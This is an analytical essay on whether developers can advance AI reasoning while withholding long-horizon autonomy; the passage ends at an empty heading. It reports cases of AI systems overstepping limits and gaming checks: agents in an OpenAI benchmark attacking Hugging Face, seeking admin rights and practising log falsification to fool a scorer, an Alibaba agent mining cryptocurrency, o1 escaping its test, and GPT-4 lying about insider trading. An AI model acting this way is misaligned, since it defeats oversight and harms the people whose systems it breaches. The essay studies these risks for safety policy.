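# Advancing AI reasoning while withholding long-term autonomous action

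## What it means to build a strong reasoner that is a weak agent

Some AI safety researchers propose that developers make language models much better at reasoning without making them much better at acting alone. A company that followed the proposal would keep improving its models at mathematical proof, data analysis and scientific explanation, and would leave out the training that teaches them to carry a job through for hours or days without human direction. A chemist could ask the resulting model why a catalyst loses activity and get a better answer than most colleagues could give, but the model would do badly if put in charge of the laboratory for a month.

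An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting, observing the result and choosing the next action. The developer withholds long-horizon autonomy, which is the ability to complete, without human direction, tasks that would take a skilled person hours or longer. The model may still use tools in small ways, such as running one web search or one calculation, but someone has to decide where the limit is.

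By 2026, AI systems had shown both strong reasoning and the ability to carry out long tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI, lists recent results that include a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch of AI runs. It also lists the conversion of Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. A reader can check a proof line by line, whereas converting Bun took a long chain of edits that each had to fit the code left by earlier ones. A developer who adopted the proposal would want more of the proofs but would not train for the conversion. However, the list does not show that the proofs came from models that lacked agent skill. The main dispute over the policy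 is whether a developer can get such proofs from a model that could not convert Bun.

### How developers make a current model

Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns probabilities to the next word or word fragment, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next fragment more probable. Repeating this over trillions of fragments gives the model broad knowledge. Developers then use post-training to make the model useful to customers, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer.

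Reasoning models need a further stage. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, mostly by reinforcement learning on checkable problems, to work through long chains of thought before answering. Suppose the problem is to find how many divisors 360 has. The training program has the model write sixteen separate attempts, and a checker compares each final answer with the right one, 24. Say that four attempts are correct. The program then changes the parameters in proportion to

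(r − b) · ∇ log p(y | x)

where x is the problem, y is everything the model wrote in one attempt, r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the average score, here 0.25. The gradient term is the direction of change that makes y more probable. A correct attempt therefore gets a push of +0.75 and a wrong one a push of −0.25, and over many problems the model's output drifts towards whatever ways of working tend to end in right answers.

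Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, explains in a primer on reasoning models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model by rewarding its final answers, regardless of the quality of its reasoning steps. The model still developed long chains of reasoning. Epoch AI cites an estimate that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, at a time when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining a single model.

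The method works best where a computer can easily check the answer, which is why mathematics and programming came first. When R1 was new, Epoch AI expected this to produce AI that beat the best people at proofs and programming but struggled to operate ordinary office software, because most jobs give slow and expensive feedback. On that forecast, something like a strong reasoner that is a weak agent would have appeared for a while without anyone choosing it. But the gap between reasoning and agency could not last in software, where automatic tests can check a two-week job almost as easily as a short exercise, so a developer who wants to keep the gap has to do so deliberately.

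Agent-specific training closes the gap by training the model on multi-step tasks with tools and environments instead of self-contained problems. The update rule can be exactly the one above, but y contains something different. Instead of one uninterrupted piece of reasoning, an attempt might consist of two hundred commands that the model issues inside a copy of a software project, with the computer's response after each one. The reward arrives only at the end, when the project's tests pass or fail. The update then strengthens early commands that helped much later, such as reading the documentation before touching the code or saving a working version before a risky change. A list of a company's training environments would therefore reveal much more about whether it has withheld this training than the name of its algorithm would.

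### From text to action

By itself, a language model only turns text into more text. It can act when a program, usually called a scaffold or harness, acts on that text. The scaffold is the code around a fixed model that calls it repeatedly, and it includes prompts, tools, memory and a control loop.

A simple scaffold is a program that sends the model a goal, a list of available commands and an empty log. The model outputs a command, for example one that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the command, adds the result to the log and sends the whole log back. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the job is finished or the budget runs out. The model's parameters never change. A programmer can write such a loop in an afternoon, but a scaffold that keeps good notes and retries failed commands will get much more out of the same model than one that does neither.

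A developer cannot prevent a model from being made into an agent merely by shipping it without tools. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) concede this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* about a system they designed not to be an agent. A user could turn it into one by asking what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened, and asking again. How well this works depends on how well the model chooses the next step after a long and messy history, which is the skill that agent-specific training builds.

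Researchers commonly measure this skill by a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate (50% unless stated otherwise). A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. Suppose a model running inside a scaffold attempts several hundred tasks. It succeeds on 95% of the ten-minute tasks, 80% of the half-hour tasks, 50% of the one-hour tasks and 10% of the four-hour tasks. Its time horizon is one hour, or half an hour at 80% success.

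A time horizon measures a task by how long it takes a person, so a model may finish an hour-long task in four minutes or run all night. A proof that takes a mathematician a week counts as a week-long task, even if the model writes it out in a single answer. For a policy that encourages long proofs but discourages long projects, a time horizon is therefore informative only if the tester says what kinds of tasks were used.

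### Where the proposal comes from

The idea predates today's AI models. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend donations to the institute, which worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. One of his objections was that it had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data at hand. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays it, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives, and leaves the user to decide what to do. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many routes and shows the best one, and has no reason to trick the driver into taking it.

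Karnofsky wanted to withhold execution, and with it any overarching goal, but not generality or foresight. His tool could in principle draw up a ten-year research programme, so long as it only printed the programme. He allowed it a fixed set of simple, safe actions for gathering data, which he thought people could gradually widen as experience justified it. The scheme depends on a programmer being able to find the point in the code where calculating stops and executing starts. Karnofsky thought this was possible in nearly all software of the day, and he was probably right. That claim is harder to make about a neural network. As Bengio and colleagues point out, a chess-playing network can propose a strong move at once, with its planning implicit in what it has learned, and no line of code marks where the planning happens.

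Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute quickly responded to Holden Karnofsky with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, which reclassified the tool as a planning oracle that does not modify itself. The writer Gwern Branwen later used the most common objection as a title, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), a peer-reviewed article, defines an oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. This definition restricts only action. Karnofsky objected that the article took for granted that an oracle was an agent shut in a box, with a goal of its own, and the article does focus on ways of controlling such a system. It concludes that an oracle might in general be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

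*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that each do a bounded job, with general ability belonging to the collection. Eric Drexler, also at Oxford, used translation as his model case. A translation system takes in one text, puts out another, and then stops. It might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, chemistry and history, but Drexler saw no reason why that knowledge should lead it to behave strategically. He therefore limited the breadth and duration of each job, but not the system's knowledge. The collection could still produce agents, and could include a service that builds them. Drexler listed as a risk that such services could make dangerous agents easier to develop.

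By 2025 the leading companies were mainly building general-purpose agents, and Bengio and colleagues wrote against that trend. They proposed Scientist AI, a system that generates theories to explain data and answers questions with probabilities. Their main aim was to withhold goals, but they also mention partial measures that would make an ordinary agent less dangerous, such as narrowing its knowledge, restricting its actions, or limiting it to short-horizon planning. Among these earlier schemes, the limit on planning comes closest to withholding long-horizon autonomy itself. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's next version, which puts whatever agency a job requires into scaffold code that people can read and audit, around a predictor with no stake in the outcome.

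### Skill, disposition and permission

These writers all say they are limiting agency, but they limit different things. "Agency" can mean the skill to complete long tasks, the disposition to pursue goals, or the permission to act. A route planner like Karnofsky's shows that the three can exist separately.

The route planner in an ordinary car computes a path in a second and displays it to the driver. If the same planner is connected to the steering of a driverless car, its output moves the car. The route-finding software is the same in both cases, and only its permission to act has increased.

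Suppose developers disconnect the planner from the car and improve it until it can run a delivery fleet for a week, reassigning parcels when a van breaks down and revising the schedule when a customer moves. If it still only prints suggestions for a human dispatcher to approve, it has the skill to run the fleet but not the permission.

Finally, suppose the simple planner is retrained with a reward each time a driver accepts its suggested route. A version that shows 35 minutes for a drive that will take 41 is accepted more often, so training favours it. The planner still cannot steer anything or manage a fleet for an hour, but training now selects its output for the effect on the driver. This is a small example of disposition. A real counterpart is training on human feedback, which Bengio and colleagues observe in the 2026 paper rewards a model's answers for their effect on the people who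 rate them.

Bengio and colleagues made a similar division in their 2025 paper. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness, and intelligence. A person with locked-in syndrome, they write, has no affordances, however intelligent that person is. Affordances correspond to permission and goal-directedness to disposition. Intelligence is broader than skill at long tasks, because it includes all knowledge and reasoning. Building a strong reasoner that is a weak agent therefore means separating reasoning from skill at long tasks and improving only the first, which none of the older proposals required.

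Permission, skill and disposition also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. An outsider can check permission by reading which tools a company lets its model call, for how long, and who approves the model's actions. But permission is also the easiest of the three to restore, since anyone who can call the model can write a scaffold. Tests can reveal skill, provided that the tester makes a serious effort to get the best performance out of the model. Disposition is the hardest to check, partly because, as Bengio and colleagues note, some current systems can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour to it. A developer who declines to train a model for long-horizon autonomy is limiting its skill. If this succeeds, the model will fail at month-long projects even when someone gives it tools and a goal, but it may still flatter or mislead the person asking the questions.

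### The questions a developer has to answer

Carrying out the policy requires a series of decisions, and a mistake in an early one can make the later work pointless.

1. Is long-horizon autonomy the right thing to hold back, and can reasoning improve without it? If skill at long tasks arrives free with skill at hard proofs, there is nothing to withhold.
2. Where does long reasoning end and autonomous action begin? Engineers need a written rule that tells them whether, say, a literature search with forty queries counts.
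3. Which stage of training supplies agent skill: pretraining, reinforcement learning on checkable problems, or agent-specific training?
4. Which training choices keep that skill weak, and would a different kind of system, such as the predictor that Bengio and colleagues describe, do the job better?
5. How much latent agency remains, meaning agent skill that the model already has but does not show until a scaffold, tools or light fine-tuning bring it out?
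6. Should the developer withhold autonomy in training, or train a capable agent and restrict it in deployment?
7. How far could the finished reasoner speed up AI research, including research that leads to strong agents?
8. What does the restraint cost in revenue and in scientific results, and how much of its benefit survives if competitors sell agents and other groups publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, scaffold and fine-tune?

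## Why long-term autonomous action is singled out, and whether it can be separated from intelligence

Withholding a single skill makes sense only if that skill carries much of the danger and reasoning can improve without it. The argument for singling out long-horizon autonomy has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers reward agents for results that arrive many steps after the actions behind them.
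2. Over many steps, some intermediate goals help with almost any task, such as staying in operation, gaining access and resources, and avoiding correction. Rewarding the result strengthens the actions that serve those goals.
3. Nobody can describe a task so exactly that every harmful way of completing it fails to earn the reward.
4. An agent with tools can take these actions itself, often before a person notices.
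5. Therefore a developer who does not train models for long tasks avoids much of the risk.

The length of a task can determine whether training encourages an agent to collect extra resources. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance at each step of meeting something that ends the job, and that an operator stopping the run counts as a failure just as an expired password does. A 200-step job then succeeds with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%. If the agent first spends five steps collecting spare passwords and a second machine, and this cuts the chance of failure to 0.2% a step, the probability of success rises to 0.99^5 × 0.998^200, or about 64%. Training that strengthens whatever came before a success will therefore strengthen the collecting. On a five-step job, the same detour lowers the probability of success from 95.1% to 94.2%, so training discourages it.

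Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the work on Scientist AI, gives the fullest recent version of the argument in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026). He divides reinforcement learning into reasoning training, agentic training and alignment training, the last of which rewards behaviour that human raters approve of. After all three, a model behaves as if rewards were still coming. Bengio calls such a system goal-seeking in the sense that a plant seeks sunlight. He uses the term to predict what the system will do, without claiming that it is conscious. To anticipate what a more capable agent will do, he suggests asking what a rational goal-seeker would do in its place.

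Bengio's diagnosis covers much more than long tasks. Alignment training can produce flattery within a single answer, and pretraining teaches a model to imitate text by people who had goals of their own. On this account, a developer who left out only agentic training would still end up with some goals that nobody chose. His remedy is broader too. TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026), an Italian summary of the post, reports that he wants developers to hold back any system whose safety documentation would not convince independent experts, and to explore alternatives to both imitation and current reinforcement learning. He also expects more capable systems to get better at hiding misbehaviour, though he calls this a hypothesis. Withholding long-horizon autonomy would address only one of the causes he lists, though it is the one that would let a model pursue an unchosen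 goal for days.

Early evidence for the premise about intermediate goals came from small cases. LawZero, the research organisation Bengio founded, uses the term "implicit agency" for a model's tendency to act as though it had its own goals. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* opens with an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that connected to an outside computer, effectively putting a backdoor in the company's firewall. According to Clubic's *Les agents IA chinois adoptent déjà les mauvaises habitudes des agents américains*, the agent then mined cryptocurrency until security systems stopped it. Nobody had asked it for money or computing power, which are useful for almost any goal. But the Reuters review that Clubic was relaying, which covered more than 200 documents, found no Chinese agent that had managed to act freely on the internet or resist a shutdown attempt.

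### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents reached another company's systems while OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models, running with reduced safeguards, had gained internet access and compromised both its own research infrastructure and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

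*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had set up and used an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Of these agents, about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

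The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the required way, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually working on one of these. Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the proof string without breaking into anything. But they assumed in their written reasoning that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a string obtained that way. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The investigators judged this a more important motive than stealing answers. OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents were trying to get around.

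The record supports the premise about intermediate goals fairly well. Agents built communication channels, sought administrator rights, and developed ways to falsify the log of their own actions. About 7% of them tried out these falsification methods in small tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about falsified logs was always about the automated scorer and never about deceiving people. That is a narrower form of avoiding correction than the argument predicts, though a falsified log also misleads any person who reads it.

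The attack also shows how quickly agents can act on such goals. The main board opened on the evening of July 8, the attack began on July 11, and Hugging Face cut off access on July 13. OpenAI's own infrastructure suffered further compromises until July 19. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned boards during training since May.

The agents' cooperation is harder to explain. Some ran experiments to get results that would help the others, even though this was likely to make them fail their own tasks. Rewarding agents for individual success would not produce this behavior. According to TuttoTech, Bengio suggested that companies may already reward agents for the success of a group, although the companies have not published the details. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some cases.

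The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, and OpenAI redacted some of the context about how it had trained the persistent model. Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and they could not rule out that the model had misled them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that METR would like future investigators to have ablation tests, in which developers remove part of the training data and see whether the behaviour goes away. Without such a test, the incident shows that long-running agents can behave as the argument predicts, but not that training on long tasks caused the behaviour. The reduced safeguards, the impossible tasks and the training to collaborate may all have contributed.

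An older experiment suggests that some of the misbehaviour can occur without long tasks. Digi24's *Cât de periculoasă poate fi IA când învață să înșele* recounts that in 2023 Apollo Research, a London company that stress-tests AI models, gave GPT-4 the role of a trader at a struggling firm. A simulated colleague passed on inside information about a merger. The model traded on it and then denied to its manager that it had known. GPT-4 predates reasoning models, and the whole episode took only a few messages. Long-horizon skill would have made the model more persistent and extended its reach, but it was already disposed to misbehave.

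### Whether acting makes a system smarter

The policy fails if reasoning cannot advance without agency, even if the risk argument is right. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs are both less competitive in the market and less intelligent than agent AIs.

Gwern's market argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person accounts for a share s of the time a process takes, removing them makes the process at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast. A trading system in which human approval takes half the time would run twice as fast without it. In a laboratory where a reaction takes nine hours and the chemist's approval takes one, the gain is only 11%. The slowdown from keeping people involved therefore depends on the work, and it grows as the other steps speed up. The argument also assumes that buyers will care enough about this to prefer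 agents, and events have borne that out. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) cites a survey of 1,000 developers of business AI in which 99% were exploring or building agents. Although "exploring" can mean very little, this is a reason to expect other companies to build agents. It does not bear on whether one company can build a strong reasoner without building agents.

Gwern's argument about intelligence is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to compute, which data to study and which experiment to run next. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear may need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial needs. He also gives a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and so work as a tool. He notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data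 to learn when acting doesn't help. It also leaves open whether the agent's advantage is large or negligible.

Joyce Chai, a computer scientist, and Peter Railton, a philosopher, reach a similar conclusion from biology and games. They argue that every action tests an expectation, and that a system learns from the mismatch between what it expected and what happened. Their main AI example is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, which improved as its developers took away human guidance and let it learn by playing against itself. But AlphaZero never needed to act outside a simulated board. They also mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as a system that people do not usually consider an agent, and few AI systems have been more useful to science.

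The policy allows much of the agency that Gwern's essay describes. His examples include a network choosing which part of its input to concentrate on and how long to compute. Reasoning models, which came later, fit his prediction well, because reinforcement learning made them better at choosing what to try next on a problem. All of these choices take place inside one answer. A model can also choose each experiment for a chemist, who runs it and reports the result back. This keeps the benefit of the model's choices but takes the laboratory some extra time. The developer does give up training the model on the outcomes of projects that it ran itself for days or weeks. How much that experience improves reasoning is an empirical question, and Gwern's examples from statistics and computer science do not settle it.

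Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, replied to Gwern that prediction on static data, a fixed body of text that the model cannot influence, supplies most of the intelligence. He argued that, for a given amount of computing, it is hard to find a better source of intelligence than predicting text, though he did not deny that agents would be useful or that people would build them. He estimated that pretraining had taken 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5, and he saw the further training as a light adapter that turned the pretrained model into a useful chatbot.

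The argument rests on that ratio, which has shifted. Against a pretraining run of $20 million, the estimated $1 million for R1's reinforcement learning would be about 5% of the total instead of 0.1%. Barak was still right that most of the spending went to pretraining. But the reinforcement learning made the model much better at mathematics, which suggests that a training stage's share of computation is a poor guide to how much ability it adds. If a cheap final stage can add so much reasoning, it might also add a good deal of agency, and another developer could then easily undo the restraint.

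A model that gets most of its intelligence from static data such as human writing also learns to imitate, in detail, people pursuing goals. Gwern had thought the risk of a tool developing dangerous planning internally was mostly theoretical, until he saw how well GPT-3 could play the part of an agent after learning only to predict text.

### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, believes that skill at long tasks and goal-seeking behaviour are almost the same thing. He says that a system "wants" an outcome if it reaches it from many starting points and despite many obstacles. In this sense a chess program "wants" checkmate, because it gets there whatever its opponent plays. Long projects run into unforeseen obstacles, and a system can complete them only by returning to its target after each obstacle. Soares adds that the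 target need not be the one the developers trained for. Humans, for example, invented contraception even though evolution selected them for leaving descendants.

Much of this is encouraging for a developer deciding whether to withhold autonomy, since a model that is bad at long tasks should also be weak in this kind of wanting. But the argument becomes an objection to this approach if hard reasoning requires the same persistence. A mathematician who works on a proof for a week also returns to the target after every failed attempt, and training on hard proofs rewards a model for doing the same. The objection assumes that a model that learns to persist past false lemmas will, when given tools, also persist past the obstacles in a project, such as budgets, passwords and people. That assumption needs testing.

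Some evidence suggests that reasoning training does affect initiative. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book, describes how o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. A single episode cannot show which part of o1's training was responsible, but it counts somewhat against the view that reasoning training leaves initiative unchanged. The same page mentions that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that just returned the values a test expected. Clubic reports a similar study, in which agents faced with missing files or broken tools made up results instead of reporting failure. These cases fit Soares's point about targets, because the models pursued the appearance of a finished task.

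In the Hugging Face incident, over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it, though they acknowledged in their reasoning that the work was out of scope. Nearly all of them ran on the model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, as Soares would expect. But persistence did not determine the target in every copy, since Wijk and colleagues also describe an agent that read the same messages, classed the operation as malicious and declined to take part.

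### The plan to make an agent

Stuart Armstrong suggests in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool AI could undo its own restriction by giving good advice. Suppose someone asks it for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources at hand. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most effective of them. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. The plan might do this less openly, by getting people into the habit of consulting the tool and following its advice at every step, which has much the same effect.

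One reader objected that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop would not create an agent that kept acting. The reply was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop does not limit what the plan contains. Armstrong said that his conclusion certainly held in a toy example and that the real question was how far it generalised.

His argument assumes that the tool would make a good agent, which the policy tries to prevent. If a model goes off track after an hour of independent work, a competent adviser would recommend giving a month-long project to a person or a different system. The policy therefore weakens the argument, unless the tool recommends that it be trained as an agent or recommends someone else's agent.

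Developers have since put scaffolds around their chat models and trained them for agent work because customers wanted it. Another commenter on Armstrong's essay had asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea. A company that follows the policy will face that question every time a customer asks for a longer run or one fewer approval.

### The planning overhang

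Another objection accepts that agents are the dangerous systems and concludes that developers should build them sooner. If companies perfect planners and forecasters that have no goals, the first system with goals can consult them, so even a mediocre agent would have excellent plans from the start. If agents and planners improved together, people would encounter weak agents first and could learn from their failures. The problem is called an overhang, after the older idea of a hardware overhang, in which idle computers let a new AI program become powerful at once. On this view, building a planner almost as good as a person is worse than useless, because people can already plan that well but a future agent could not without it.

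The argument assumes that somebody will build capable agents in any case, and that those agents will be able to use a planner's advice over a long project. The first assumption has come true, but the gap between reasoning and action has so far stayed small because companies trained the same models to do both. The Hugging Face attackers, for example, did their own planning. So if some developers pushed reasoning far ahead and others later attached an agent to it, most of the overhang would come from the policy itself.

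The second premise is less certain. Advice helps an agent only if the agent can describe its situation accurately and follow the advice, and a weak agent is likely to do both badly. A skilled agent with poor judgement would gain the most, so published or easily accessible reasoners are the most worrying case.

The incident also supports the claim that early agents provide useful warnings. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Cotra's personal view that, compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She feared that there might not be another warning before it was too late. Without agents, neither the warning nor the attack would have happened, and a developer has to decide whether the lesson was worth the risk.

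### Goals in readable code

The alternative to waiting for agents with learned goals is to build agents whose goals are written in ordinary code, like the auditable scaffold that Bengio and colleagues put around their predictor. They distinguish predicting what an agent would do from being an agent that chooses its predictions for their effects. An honest predictor can forecast deception, or the consequences of its own answers, without preferring any of those outcomes. Anyone investigating an agent built this way could look up its goal in the code. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 worth of computing on working out what had happened with the Hugging Face agents, and they did not investigate how the agents' goals arose in training.

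Readable code does not remove the pressure towards intermediate goals. If the predictor correctly estimates the two plans' chances of success in the 200-step example, at 13% and 64%, and the code picks the plan more likely to succeed, it will pick the one that begins by collecting spare passwords. But an engineer can see the rule and change it. The code could reject any plan that the predictor gives more than a 1% chance of breaching someone's access rules, which would stop the collecting even if it made success more likely.

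This works only if the predictor keeps reporting the breach truthfully, so the case rests on an empirical premise about training. Bengio and colleagues give a formal argument that a suitable training process would produce such a predictor. A commenter on their earlier paper doubted that the distinction between predictor and agent is fundamental, since a network that rates chess moves by quality is a classifier if we call its output "ratings" and a player if we call the same output "moves". The commenter is right that the label doesn't determine whether the whole system is safe. But the rating network can still be safer than a player trained to win, provided that its training never rewarded a rating for what happened after someone acted on it.

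## Drawing a line between long reasoning and autonomous action

The same network can rate chess moves or play them, so an inspector who examines only the model cannot tell whether a company has built a reasoner or an agent. Running time does not distinguish the two either, because a model can work on a theorem all night without affecting anything outside its own text, while a coding agent can delete a customer's database in its first minute. A company that promises to withhold long-term autonomous action therefore needs a rule that outsiders can check.

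Five kinds of evidence could support a rule separating long reasoning from autonomous action: the model's time horizon, the number of actions it takes without approval, the tools it can reach, what its training rewarded, and whether it has goals. Time horizon measures the model's skill, action counts and tool lists describe what it is permitted to do, and goals are part of its disposition. The training record shows how the developer shaped both skill and disposition. A company can formally satisfy a requirement based on any one of the five while defeating its purpose.

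### Time horizon

Under a time-horizon rule, a developer might promise not to release a model that completes half or more of the agent tasks that take a skilled person an hour. This is the most direct check on the policy because it measures the skill the developer has promised to withhold. An outside organisation such as METR could run the test if its suite has enough tasks of about that length. The developer would have to give the testers its best internal scaffold, enough computing budget for a serious attempt, and a version of the model without the filters that customers get. The testers would also have to leave out self-contained problems such as proofs.

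The result depends heavily on the scaffold, so a company can get under the limit by supplying a poor one. Suppose a model completes half of one-hour tasks. A customer splits an eight-hour job into eight one-hour parts, writes an automatic check for each, and lets the model try each part up to four times. If the attempts are independent, each part succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94%, and the whole job with probability 0.9375^8, or about 60%. Without the checks and retries, the model would complete all eight parts about 0.4% of the time.

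In practice, a model's attempts at a task are not independent, because it tends to repeat a misreading, and many jobs do not divide neatly into parts. Still, the same model could be at a one-hour limit in the tester's scaffold and exceed an eight-hour limit in the customer's.

### Counting actions without approval

In *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, IBM researcher Osogami (2025) proposes that regulators limit how many actions an agent takes in a row before a person steps in. Designers can leave out any action that is dangerous by itself, such as launching a weapon, and a few harmless actions in a row are probably still harmless, but nobody can be as confident about thousands of well-chosen actions. Under his simplest rule, a regulator would permit sequences of T actions only after seeing enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low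 risk. Osogami intends the limit to grow slowly under this rule.

A developer would submit a list of the actions the agent may take by itself, the maximum length of a sequence and how the developer counts it, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The regulator would not need to know the state of the world in which the agent acts. Osogami regards this as the main advantage, because nobody can observe enough of the world to tell which states are dangerous, while a log of actions is easy to keep.

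The third item is very hard to supply because a developer can test only a sample of what an agent might do. An agent with 20 possible actions has 20^10, or about ten trillion, sequences of ten actions. If n independent runs all finish without a disaster, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the chance of one is below about 3/n per run. Three thousand clean runs would therefore still allow a risk of up to about one in a thousand per run, which is far too high if the disaster is irreversible.

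What counts as an action matters just as much. Osogami suggests counting actions with tangible effects, such as calls to outside software or dealings with people, and ignoring individual tokens and internal reasoning. That lets a model reason without limit, but it also lets the developer choose a unit that keeps the count low. An agent that writes a script of 5,000 commands and then runs it has taken one action if the developer counts tool calls. Human approval can also become a formality, since a person who has to approve 400 actions an hour has nine seconds for each.

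A company could also pass work from one agent to the next, so a hundred agents limited to 50 actions each could take 5,000 in total. Osogami would treat their joint work as a single graph of linked actions and limit its size. On that view, the message board in the Hugging Face incident joined all the agents that used it into one very large graph, but a regulator would have had to know the board existed to enforce the limit. He has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance.

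He suggests that the agent could enforce the limit itself by tracking its actions and shutting down when it reaches the limit. A counter that the agent cannot edit would be better, because some of the Hugging Face agents practised falsifying their own logs.

### Access to tools that change the world

A tool rule bars the model from any action that changes the world outside its workspace. It limits what Bengio and colleagues call affordances. An auditor can check the rule by reading the list of tools, the network settings and the stored passwords, and by trying to get out of the workspace. The developer would give the auditor the tool list, settings and passwords, along with its usage logs.

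It is difficult to decide what counts as a change. A web search request can carry information to whoever runs the site, even though searching looks like reading. Code that runs in a sandbox, an isolated computer, may alter only files that the company deletes an hour later. If the isolation fails, as it did at OpenAI in July 2026, the same code can change things outside the sandbox.

Even a model with no tools affects the world through the people who read its output. Osogami recalls a legal team that filed a court document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. A customer can also add a scaffold, and the developer would still comply with the rule because it shipped no tools. To close this gap, the rule would have to cover the customer too.

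### What the training rewarded

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* article whose authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes a rule about how developers build long-term planning agents. The Center for AI Policy, which interviewed lead author Michael Cohen, defines such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to favour one plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

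Cohen and colleagues doubt that tests would uncover the dangerous tendencies of a highly capable agent of this kind. They therefore want governments to bar developers from building one and to strictly control the resources needed. They also propose mandatory reporting.

Under the rule, regulators would list the capabilities that would let an agent escape human control, estimate how much computation and what sort of training would produce them, and forbid such training above that amount of computation. In the interview, Cohen called the computation threshold crude and did not expect anyone to draw a tight boundary soon, so the ban would also stop some harmless systems. He would exempt systems that purely imitate humans, because he thinks they would not use their abilities for radically superhuman ends.

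The word "designed" lets a developer say that it designed its model to reason and that the planning was a side effect. A developer that wants outsiders to be able to check its restraint could instead disclose a list of every training environment, the largest number of actions in one attempt, and the code that computes the reward. Outsiders can't reconstruct these from the finished model, so an auditor would need access to the company's records.

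Such records can still mislead. A company could train one model on week-long projects, save transcripts of its successes, and train a second model to imitate them. The second model's training would never have rewarded a long sequence of actions, so the auditor also has to ask where its training data came from.

A company could also reward the outcome of a long project one step at a time. Suppose that, at each point in a project, another model estimates the probability that it will succeed, and the reward for each step is the change in that estimate. If the estimate goes from 0.20 to 0.35, then to 0.30 and finally to 1.00, the three steps earn +0.15, −0.05 and +0.70. The total is 0.80, the final estimate minus the first, because the intermediate values cancel. They would also cancel over three thousand steps. The company could truthfully say that every reward was for a single step, even though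 the training favoured whatever led to success at the end.

It is also unclear what counts as a "long" outcome for a proof, which may take ten hours to write before a checker scores it. Cohen's own idea for a safer system suggests one answer. He describes an AI that talks to a person in a sealed room, where the episode ends before the door opens, so the AI's reward cannot depend on anything that happens outside. By this standard, a ten-hour proof raises no concern, because its score depends only on the text. But a coding agent trained inside a sealed copy of a software project might also pass, even though it would learn the persistence that the policy is meant to withhold. A rule about training therefore has to limit both the number of actions in each attempt and what the reward can depend on.

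### Goal-directedness

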